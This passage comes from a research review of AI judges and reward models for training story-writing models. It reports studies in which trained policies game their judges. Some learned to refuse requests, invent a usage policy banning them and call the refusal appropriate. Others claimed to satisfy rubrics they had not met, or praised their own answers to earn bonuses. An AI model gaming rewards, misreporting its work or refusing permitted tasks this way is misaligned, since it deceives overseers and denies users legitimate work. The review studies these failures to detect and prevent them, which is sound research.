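The newer judges average 57.7%, slightly better than the older judges' 53.9%, but they were tested on different pairs and the group includes no Claude or Gemini model. With 263 pairs, each figure could easily be off by five or six points, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, there is no sign that newer general-purpose models can reliably predict which story readers prefer. Giving the judges a rubric left the average almost unchanged, at 57.8%. On creative writing, the judges were no less accurate with longer texts, and some were more accurate.

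DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave contradictory verdicts on 62% of pairs when the order of the stories was swapped, but on the remaining pairs it had the highest accuracy in the table, about 72%. A developer could run it on each pair in both orders and discard the contradictory verdicts. The order effect is fairly harmless if the developer swaps or shuffles the stories, because it then adds only random noise. If the policy's story always came first, the judge would reward it for its position.

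### Consistent judges can be consistently wrong

Kimi-K2.6 gave the most consistent verdicts in the table, but they were right only 57% of the time. This matters because researchers often present agreement between judges, or between repeated runs of one judge, as evidence of quality.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, present a system for scoring literary quality and report more than 94% agreement between two raters. The system scored 50 classics, 30 pulp stories from commercial magazines and 20 stories by language models, rating each from 1 to 5 on cultural, emotional and philosophical qualities. One rater revised its scores over five rounds, and a second scored the story separately. Scores less than half a point apart counted as agreement.

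Both raters were GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, so they would share any blind spot and agree about the stories they misjudge. Half a point is also a wide margin when most scores are close together. The classics' emotional scores had a standard deviation of only 0.31. If the scores follow a bell curve, two classics picked at random would be within half a point of each other about 75% of the time.

Wang and Zhou also had the model score each story from its title and author alone. The average was 3.72, compared with 3.74 when it saw only the text. They suggest that reading a story and recalling what critics think of it may lead to the same assessment, though they acknowledge that the model may recognise famous works from their style. The machine-written stories make the first explanation less convincing, because the model scored them from their titles even though critics haven't written about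 them. The averages could also be this close even if individual stories got different scores under the two conditions.

The system scored the classics highest, at 4.02, followed by pulp at 3.85 and machine-written stories at 2.83. This order is plausible, but no readers rated the classics or the pulp for the study. The scores show that the model can distinguish famous literature from open models' stories, which is easier than choosing between two competent drafts.

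Agreement between different models is more informative, but as with the English scripts, several models can agree with each other and still disagree with people. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ rate 30 texts, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The texts ranged from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts, so any sensible judge should produce a similar ranking. The models could also have absorbed the same opinions from overlapping training text.

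### Does written reasoning help?

Researchers disagree about whether a judge should write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Writing out the reasoning made the generative reward model of Fein and colleagues less accurate. But Ying and colleagues credit reasoning for the success of generative reward models, and Li and colleagues had their RLCS judge reason before every choice. These results may not conflict, because the experiments differ in many ways.

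| Work | Texts and labels | How the model learned to reason | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit stories, readers' votes | By imitating GPT-4.1's explanations | Same kind of model, 78% without reasoning and 72% with it |
| Li and colleagues, RLCS | Story continuations, 500 test pairs labelled by screenwriters | By imitating selected analyses, then by reinforcement learning | Scalar model 54.1%, reasoning model 68.3% |
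| Ying and colleagues | Machine-written texts in eight genres, trained annotators | In earlier training by other developers | Scalar models 52.7%, reasoning models about 65% |
| Chen and colleagues | A sample of the same texts and labels | No special training as a judge | Same model, 61.6% with thinking off and 63.9% with it on |

Only the first and last rows compare similar models with and without reasoning. The comparison by Ying and colleagues can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because their scalar and generative models also differ in base model and training data. Their results suggest that something other than reasoning matters more. All three generative models reason before they choose, but two with 7 billion parameters scored 56.8% and 81.8% in English, and the weaker one did worse than the scalar RM-Mistral-7B. Among their zero-shot judges, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation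 between reasoning ability and accuracy.

The drop that Fein and colleagues found may come from how they trained their model to reason. It learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which as a zero-shot judge agreed with Reddit voters only 70% of the time, so it might well end up near 72%. Imitation also trains the model on every word of the explanation, so the single letter that gives the verdict is a small part of what it learns, whereas a model trained only to output "A" or "B" is trained entirely on the verdict.

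Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it rewards the reasoning only when the verdict is right. The RLCS judge's gain of about five points from reinforcement learning fits this explanation. So does the finding by Fein and colleagues that their reasoning models improved with size, up to 74%, while the models without reasoning hardly changed. Perhaps a larger model can learn to imitate explanations and still get the verdict right. These results are only hints, since nobody has tested the explanation directly.

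Another possibility is that reasoning helps judges predict some labels more than others. A vote on Reddit may record a quick reaction to a joke or a twist, which a judge could discount after a long analysis. A screenwriter's or trained annotator's choice is more likely to follow from criteria that a judge can spell out. Fein and colleagues found that zero-shot judges were right nearly 15 percentage points more often when their explanations discussed plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

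Chen and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because one model judged the same texts with its thinking mode on and off. But the gain was 12 more correct verdicts out of 526, which could be luck. Thinking also made the model's choices depend slightly more on the order of the texts, and lowered its average score across all the benchmark's tasks from 57.6% to 52.5%.

### Do judges mean what they write?

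Reasoning that doesn't make a judge more accurate would still be useful if it showed developers what the judge rewards. To test whether it does, Moëll took passages by five famous authors, damaged one feature at a time and asked DeepSeek R1 to score each version out of 10. For example, he changed "spiteful" to "mean" in the opening of *Beloved*.

DeepSeek often praised precise vocabulary in its written reasoning, but simplifying the vocabulary lowered a passage's score by only 0.4 points on average. Removing the imagery lowered it by 0.6, replacing the author's voice with neutral prose by 2.3, and breaking up the sentence structure by 2.8. A policy trained on this judge would therefore get most of its reward from complex sentences and a distinctive voice, although a developer who read the explanations would expect it to learn to choose words more carefully.

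The experiment has a few weaknesses. The model recognised four of the five literary texts in the original set, so it may have kept giving the Morrison passage high marks because it recognised the source. Moëll also didn't ask people to rate the damaged versions, and they might not mind "mean" either. The result seems at odds with Heilig's finding that far-fetched vocabulary raises a judge's scores. But Heilig used different models and added strange words to plain text, whereas Moëll removed good words from famous prose. A judge could give higher scores for conspicuous words without giving lower ones when a precise word is missing.

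To settle the dispute over reasoning, researchers could train five judges from the same base model on the same pairs. One would output a score, and two would output only a letter for the better story. The other two would learn to imitate written reasoning before giving the letter. One judge of each of the last two types would also get reinforcement learning on its verdicts, to separate the effect of reasoning from that of extra training. The test pairs should include both readers' votes and experts' choices, and both human and machine writing. About 2,500 pairs of each kind, as in LitBench, would be enough to detect a difference of about three points, but 263 would be too few. Researchers should also train a policy with each judge, because readers will see the policy's stories rather than the judge's accuracy.

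### The best of 64 against the worst

Most agreement rates for stories are measured on existing sets of texts, but in training the judge has to choose between new stories written by the policy. Fein and colleagues therefore tried a test closer to training. For each of 40 prompts, they used their scalar reward model to rank 64 GPT-written stories, then paired the top story with the bottom one. They showed these pairs to 46 people in the US and UK, and 10 to 13 people judged each pair.

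Readers chose the model's top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The model had agreed with Reddit voters on 78% of the test pairs, so its margin of agreement over disagreement fell from 56 percentage points to 13.

The 56.4% also comes from the pairs that should have been easiest, the stories the model scored best and worst out of 64. If the scores follow a bell curve, those two stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, while two picked at random differ by only about 1.1. If readers' preferences also follow the Bradley-Terry formula and rise steadily with the difference in score, 56.4% for the extremes implies only about 51.5% for a typical pair, a net signal of 0.03. This is a rough estimate, but training mostly compares typical stories, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify the noise in their scores.

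Fein and colleagues take the result as confirmation that their reward model works on machine-written stories and could guide future writing systems. The data suggest that it beats guessing. However, the 400 to 520 votes cover only 40 pairs, so the likely range for the true rate is wider than the 52% to 61% that fully independent votes would give. Part of the drop from 78% comes from counting single readers' choices, which are noisier than the sum of many upvotes.

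There are several reasons why accuracy on people's stories may not carry over to a model's:

- **The stories are more alike.** Reddit users differ greatly in skill, ideas and voice. One model's stories for a single prompt often share all three, and readers may not care much which they get.
- **Useful clues stop being useful.** Reddit voters liked detailed inner thoughts, for example. If nearly all of a model's stories contain them, their presence no longer separates good stories from bad ones.
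- **Models have faults of their own.** The Reddit-trained model has never seen readers reject a stock phrase that language models overuse.
- **Extreme scores contain extreme errors.** The story at the top of 64 is partly there because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it. The more candidates there are, the more chances the model has to overrate one badly.

WQRM, which was trained on editors' changes to models' paragraphs, did better on machine-written text, agreeing with professional writers 66% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the texts were shorter and the readers more expert, but it supports training a reward model on the kind of text it will judge. For a policy in training, that means collecting readers' choices between the policy's own stories, and collecting more as its writing changes.

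### Which readers count

A judge that perfectly predicts one group's taste could still predict another's badly. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, show how far popular taste can favour machine-written stories. They took ten prize-winning stories of about 500 words from a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a premise, then wrote a new one of the same length from that premise without seeing the original. Each of 101 people read five pairs, without being told where the stories came from, and said which story they enjoyed more and which was kitschier. GPT-4o's stories won 67% of the 505 votes for enjoyment.

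In one of the originals, a man drinks alone on a park bench and remembers searching a playground for a girl called Bella while other parents hurried their children away. In GPT-4o's version, a father holds his dead daughter's stuffed lion and eventually resolves to honour her memory by trying to change. The second story explains the father's feelings and ends with some comfort.

Klinge and colleagues define kitsch as work that has the surface of art but aims for mass appeal. It relies on emotions that nearly everyone shares and presents them in a familiar, competent style. Participants first chose one of four definitions of kitsch. Those who defined it as emotionally charged content named GPT-4o's story as the kitschier one in 85% of their votes. That share was 71% among those who defined it as writing that is easy to take in, but only 32% among those who defined it simply as bad art. All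 four groups preferred GPT-4o's stories, in about 60% to 72% of their votes.

Kitschiness even seemed to be part of why some readers liked a story. People who defined kitsch as easy reading had an 80% chance of enjoying GPT-4o's story more when they found it kitschier than the other story, and a 52% chance when they didn't.

Klinge and colleagues argue that training causes this. They say models first learn to continue text in likely ways, which favours conventional writing, and then learn from rewards based on what people like, which favours mass appeal. The argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it used one model and didn't compare its stories with those of a version not trained on preferences. It also used only ten pairs, and a different ten might have given a noticeably different percentage.

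Experts have been harder to please. In *Art or Artifice* (2024), experienced writers applied a set of creativity tests to short stories, and the models' stories passed far fewer of them than stories from the New Yorker did. Those models are now several generations old. In the newer WritingPreferenceBench, the preferred English texts averaged 2.91 out of 3, close to the mark for publishable writing. But that average excludes the rejected text in each pair, and the annotators came from a professional annotation service and did not compare the texts with published writing by people. In the experiment by Motwani and colleagues, professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories, but only to those of an untrained model. Such results show that models' writing can improve in experts' eyes, but not whether experts would now choose it over a good writer's.

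*The Reader is the Metric* describes two profiles of reader, and even the writing students were split between them, so the division isn't simply between experts and everyone else. If readers in the two profiles want different things, an average over all readers may describe neither group's preferences.

For example, suppose that lay readers prefer comforting endings to unresolved ones 67% of the time and professional writers prefer them 20% of the time. Lay readers' votes then favour comforting endings by 34 percentage points, and writers' votes favour unresolved ones by 60. Pooling equal numbers of votes leaves a 13-point preference for unresolved endings. A policy rewarded according to the pooled votes would learn to write endings that most of the lay readers don't want, and would learn more slowly than if it had only the writers' votes. A developer could avoid this by training a separate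 judge for each group, or by choosing one group and reporting how well the judge predicts its choices.

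## What happens when training against a judge continues

Training changes what the policy writes, so a judge can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. Over-optimisation sets in when the judge's scores keep rising while the writing stalls or gets worse. Researchers have measured when this happens in general instruction-following, medicine and science, but we have to infer how far their results apply to stories.

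### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives formulas for over-optimisation that later researchers still use. Human raters would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to general instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one. The policy's score from the smaller model kept rising, while its score from the gold model rose at first and later fell.

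The gold score followed a regular curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, then:

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The starting model's reward is set to zero. Quality improves faster with a larger α, and the gains shrink and turn into losses sooner with a larger β. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of candidates, so choosing from more candidates optimizes more strongly against the reward model.

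The values in this table are illustrative, with α = 1 and β = 0.4 for both methods.

| d | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 1.25 | 0.63 (peak, n of about 12) | 1.14 |
| 2.5 | 0 (n of about 1,400) | 1.58 |
| 4.5 | needs over a billion candidates | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | | 1.35 |
| 12 | | 0.07 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 1.25. With about 1,400 candidates, the text the reward model picks is no better on average than one chosen at random. Reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5, or d of about 4.5, and its gain is gone by about d = 12. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would not see either peak.

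The two columns don't show which method is better, because in reality each method has its own α and β. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. When they compared the methods at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from texts unlike those the reward model was trained on, where the patterns it relies on no longer hold. For instance, one striking metaphor per page might be a sign of good prose in a story judge's training examples. If the policy learns to write ten per page, the judge has no examples showing that readers lose patience. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. Suppose a judge's score is a story's merit plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with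 the same spread. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of merit on average, however high the score goes, so the noise slows improvement but doesn't make the stories worse.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could take more optimisation before quality fell. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one but over-optimised by about the same amount.

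These curves show how far a small model's judgments differ from a large model's. The large model's judgments may also differ from people's, and Gao and colleagues say their experiment doesn't capture that difference.

### The same pattern with AI judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted those curves too. These methods have no separate reward model, so overoptimization can occur without one.

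In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the pattern with rubric judges. They trained open Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions. On medicine, both judges' scores for the 8B model rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 that score had fallen, while GPT-4o-mini's had climbed to 72%. On science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

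The stronger judge may be too strict or too lenient, but a constant bias would only shift its whole curve up or down, not make one judge's score fall while the other's rose. A bias that grew as the answers changed could, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out from their two curves.

A more accurate judge can help a model keep improving for longer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares two medical models, one trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that agreed much more closely with a panel of three leading models. The first model's score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the second model's score was still rising when training ended.

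But the rubric itself can be the weak point. Judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model on 85.8% of medical prompts, while similar judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, so the policy could raise its reward by adding material. The POLARIS rubric for stories puts more weight on faults than on merits, which should reduce the reward for padding, but it still depends largely on covering the right faults.

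### Winning at creative writing by refusing to write

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger model can also be a poor substitute for a reader. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores on general instructions. Some of these smaller judges scored immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained policies against both kinds of judge for up to 1,200 steps.

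Training against judges that didn't reason produced the familiar pattern, in which those judges' scores rose while the gold judge's fell. Training against reasoning judges raised the gold judge's scores to very high levels, but the outputs showed that the trained models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declare the refusal appropriate.

The trick also worked on another judge. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred responses from a small Llama policy trained this way to those from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, even though the policy might well not write a story when asked for one.

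This experiment is the closest to fiction of those in this section that follow a policy through long training, although its training prompts covered instructions of all kinds. It also makes a rising score from a stronger judge less reassuring. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges had agreed with the gold judge at similar rates on existing texts, so those rates were little help in predicting how differently the two kinds of judge would affect a policy.

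### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows a text's true quality, so it is hard to tell when hacking starts. Wang and colleagues got around this by adding a bias of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), the reward is

J_biased = J_unbiased + α × b

J_unbiased is a "clean" judge's rubric score, from 0 to 1. A second judge looks for one chosen feature and sets b to 1 if it finds that feature and 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus is α, which is unrelated to the α in the curves above and is 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 and the feature gets 1.1, so it beats an answer with a clean score of 0.9 that lacks the feature. The policy learns from the total, but the researchers can track the two parts separately.

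The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were copies of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers trained it on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. They tested four biases on each task:

- **Lexical:** a bonus for particular words or phrases, such as "feel free".
- **Tone:** a bonus for expressions of good wishes.
- **Self-praise:** a bonus for saying that the answer is good.
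- **Format:** a bonus for a particular structure, such as a strict division into three parts.

Wang and colleagues counted hacking as started once the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature had both passed a threshold. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

| Training task | Added bias | Odds ratio | Step where hacking started | WritingBench score afterwards |
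|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | | | 4.4 |
| Instructions | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 3.9 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 4.0 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 3.9 |
| Instructions | Tone | | No hacking | |
| Health | None | | | 4.1 |
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 4.0 |
| Health | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 4.0 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 3.3 |
| Health | Format | | No hacking | |

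The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded feature was too rare in the other two for the policy to discover it in time.

### Why some biases take longer to exploit

The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. If a feature appears in 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones, the ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9) = 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

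On each task, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training for good answers also makes the feature more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often and learns to produce the feature. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the clean part of the reward discouraged it, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it.

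With only three hacked runs per task, this pattern is tentative and worth testing further. The size of the bonus also mattered. For the lexical bias on health questions, raising α from 0.3 to 1 made hacking start at step 70 instead of step 133.

The second finding is that once hacking had started, the feature that was hardest for the policy to produce spread most slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy directly for each feature, it produced the lexical feature every time, the tone in 98.7% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. During training, the share of answers with the rewarded format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whereas the lexical feature on health questions went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. A larger bonus didn't make the format spread faster. Format was the only difficult feature, though, so something else about it could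 explain its slow spread.

If both findings apply to fiction, a judge's preference for ornate metaphors would be easy to exploit. Such metaphors often appear in admired prose, so a policy should start earning the extra reward early, and language models write them easily, so they should quickly become more common. A preference for intricate plots would be harder to exploit, because the policy would have to construct such a plot.

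### What happened to the models' writing

WritingBench, the automated benchmark in the table, is the only measure of writing in the CHERRL experiments. The untrained policy scored 4.5. Training on instructions with the clean judge lowered the score to 4.4, and planted biases lowered it to between 3.9 and 4.0. Training on health questions with the clean judge lowered it to 4.1. The lexical and tone biases lowered it by only another 0.1 each, while self-praise lowered it by another 0.8.

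So hacking was only part of the reason for the lower scores. A model trained on medical answers may also get a little worse at other kinds of writing. None of the policies were trained on stories, and WritingBench is an imperfect guide, since it ranked Jia and colleagues' gibberish-prone policy first.

In one case, scores on Arena-Hard, another automated benchmark, did not show the damage. The policy that had learned to praise itself while following instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained with the clean judge. On a test of following instructions, the same two policies scored 23.7 and 33.3, respectively. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hacked style happened to suit the model that judges Arena-Hard.

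### Predicting which flaw comes first

Rarity also mattered when Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict, in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They calculated a pattern's "exposure" by multiplying how often the policy produces it by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. For example, if 2% of outputs contain a pattern and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is 0.012, or about three undeserved rewards in each batch of 256 outputs. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted the right pattern in only 6. All 12 runs used hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often one of the few in its group to earn a reward and so gets a large advantage. The tasks were mathematical, the policy was small, and the patterns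 were so rare that the researchers had to seed them in its earlier training. A story judge also gives graded scores instead of accepting or rejecting an answer. Still, the result suggests that developers should sample the policy's own stories before training and check which common habits the judge overrates.

### KL penalties and early stopping

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists several defences, including KL penalties, groups of reward models and corrections for length. None of the studies reported here tested these defences by comparing readers' ratings of stories from policies trained with and without them. The evidence on them comes mostly from other tasks, with models as judges.

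Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner. At a given distance from the starting model, though, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. They warn that other settings might give a different result. Liu, Yu and colleagues also didn't find that a KL penalty improved performance, and left it out of their main experiments.

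Stopping early would work well if developers knew when to stop, but they can't judge this from the judge's own score. In the medical and scientific runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that score always peaked at or near the last checkpoint. The researchers tried a signal that needs no other judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and calculated how likely it would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. A higher likelihood meant the policy had absorbed more of the rubric.

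This measure correlated with the panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of their peak in every run. It would be easy to try on a story-writing policy trained with a fixed rubric, but it can't detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the measure kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers.

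### Several judges, or a changing rubric

Adding judges helps only when they make different mistakes. The title of a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, states that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The invented usage policies fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so adding GPT-4.1 as a second judge would probably not have prevented them. A judge unrelated to the first may be a better choice.

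In the medical and scientific experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as gpt-oss-120b, but the two judges made similar kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. Both often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one therefore seems more useful than combining their votes.

Yang and colleagues tried a way to vary the reward that takes less compute. At each training step, their method drops a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria, so the same trick doesn't earn a reward every time. All answers to a prompt are still scored on the same criteria, which keeps GRPO's comparison fair. Dropping criteria slowed the decline in the stronger judge's scores but didn't stop it. On science, the 8B model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped.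 The model's peak score on medicine barely changed.

Motwani and colleagues' changing rubric has a similar purpose. It is the closest thing here to a defence tested on stories, though only a model judged the test.

### Length controls and vetoes

Length is an obvious bias to correct because a program can measure it. In the work on direct alignment, a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but didn't reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Controlling length can stop a policy from padding its stories, but it doesn't correct any other bias. Liu, Muston and colleagues and Rajendhran and colleagues built length penalties into their story training as a precaution, not to test them.

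A veto like the one Huang and colleagues used is stricter because it cancels the whole reward. *CARE* (2026), which also uses a veto, describes earlier ones as effective. But part of the evidence it cites is the work of Huang and colleagues, who did not run a comparison without the veto.

A policy can also exploit another flaw once the first is blocked. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of their mathematical runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different pattern only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

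*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, without any planted bias, a policy increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when it had left out the explanation that the prompt asked for. The paper tried to make the judge harder to fool by having a model regrade suspicious answers and quote the text that satisfied each content criterion, so that a claim of success earned nothing by itself. This should also help with stories that claim to be deep, but it wouldn't catch an empty metaphor, which a judge can quote as easily as a good one.

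Their results show another limit on long training. At a late checkpoint, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the policy could learn from those prompts only through other reward terms, such as a length penalty.

### Reading the training logs

Wang and colleagues also built a detector that uses a language model to look for hacking in the record of a training run. The model has tools for reading samples, counting patterns and running code. It is given the prompts, outputs, total scores and rubrics, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early outputs with late ones, hypothesizes what changed, then searches for the step where the change began.

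| Run | Hacking started | Detector's estimate | Error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 | 75 | 7 |
| Health, lexical | 91 | 86 | 5 |
| Instructions, lexical | 116 | 132 | 16 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 82 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 6 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 4 |

The detector's estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format run, where hacking spread too gradually to have a clear starting step. A simpler monitor, which examined samples from fixed steps one at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The detector cost about five cents per run.

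These figures don't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm, because they cover only the six runs in which hacking occurred. The two runs without hacking could have been used to test this. The detector's explanations were less reliable than its timing. For the lexical run on health questions, it attributed the hacking to growing length, although it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence. A developer who acted on that explanation might have penalised long answers and left the real bias in place.

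The detector's task would be harder in fiction. Stock phrases are easy to count, but a gradual drift towards neat endings or overexplained feelings has no fixed wording to search for. That drift might also improve the stories, and researchers can't tell from the logs alone whether readers like it.

### Asking readers during training

Readers can settle that question, and their choices can also help to repair the judge. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of stopping periodically to train a new reward model on fresh labels. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, the predicted reward is

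d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the illustrative example, a single round that reaches d = 12 loses almost all its gain. Four rounds of distance 3 would gain about 1.7 each, or 6.7 in total. That total is surely too high for stories, because it assumes α and β stay the same in every round, and later improvements are likely to be harder to find than early ones. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

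Even without retraining the judge, developers could ask readers to compare stories from the latest checkpoint with stories from an earlier one. If readers preferred the earlier stories 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Five checks would take 1,000 comparisons, fewer than the 1,500 that three annotators made for Motwani and colleagues at the end of training.

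## When related models write and judge

The policy and its judge are often close relatives. Motwani and colleagues, for example, trained a story writer against a frozen copy of its own starting model. If a judge favours its own kind of writing, a policy could earn reward by resembling the judge instead of by writing better. People usually call this self-preference, but the word can cover five different things:

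- **Recognising its own text:** the judge can tell its own writing from other writing. This does no harm unless it affects the verdict.
- **Preferring its own text:** the judge rates its own writing above equally good writing from elsewhere.
- **Preferring a relative's text:** the judge gives the same advantage to related models, such as another model from the same developer.
- **Preferring familiar text:** the judge favours writing that it finds highly predictable, whoever wrote it.
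- **Reacting to an authorship label:** the judge changes its verdict when the prompt states who wrote the text.

### Models that recognise their own summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), a common starting point for later studies, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on pairs of news summaries. In each pair, one summary was by the judge and the other was by another model or a person. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries.

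The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, but they could still check whether the models' preferences fit one shared view of quality. Suppose GPT-4 gives an average probability of 0.7 that its own summary is better than GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 agreed, it would give its own summary 0.3, for a total of 1. A total above 1 means the two models can't both be right, and the total was above 1 for every pair of models.

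Two models with different ideas of a good summary, each writing according to its own idea, would also produce a total above 1, even if neither recognised its own work. Panickssery and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, and self-preference rose in proportion. They also told the judges who had written each summary and sometimes swapped the labels. Swapping reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one of two news datasets. It made no clear difference on the other, or for Llama 2 on either. The researchers accept that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

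### What remains after controlling for quality

A model that writes well should often prefer its own text, because that text is often better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more often a judge picks its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer by another model. If a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one 40% of the time, and a comparable model's wrong answer 36% of the time, only 4 points count as self-preference. The rest is attributed to difficulty in judging. According to a later study of story judges, described below, the paper attributes roughly 90% of measured self-preference to such difficulty.

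Stories have no wrong answers, so this method doesn't transfer directly. A measure from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, would be easier to use:

answer rank bias = average rank from outside judges − rank from the model's own judge

If outside judges place a model's story third on average and the model itself places it second, the bias is +1. Every judge ranks the same story, so its quality cancels out. Using ranks also removes the effect of a judge that scores every story generously, since this doesn't change their order. The remaining difference in taste could come from recognition, familiarity or a real merit that the outside judges missed.

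*Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies panels of judges that never score their own text, cites earlier work that adjusted for quality and still found that judges preferred text from related models.

### Judging story ideas without any prose

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge selections of story constraints instead of finished stories, in which style and quality are hard to separate. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence constraints covering events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on each other, and whether the story seemed worth telling.

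A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored their own selections significantly lower than others'.

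Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored. The average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.18 points, but it fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly the same score to everything.

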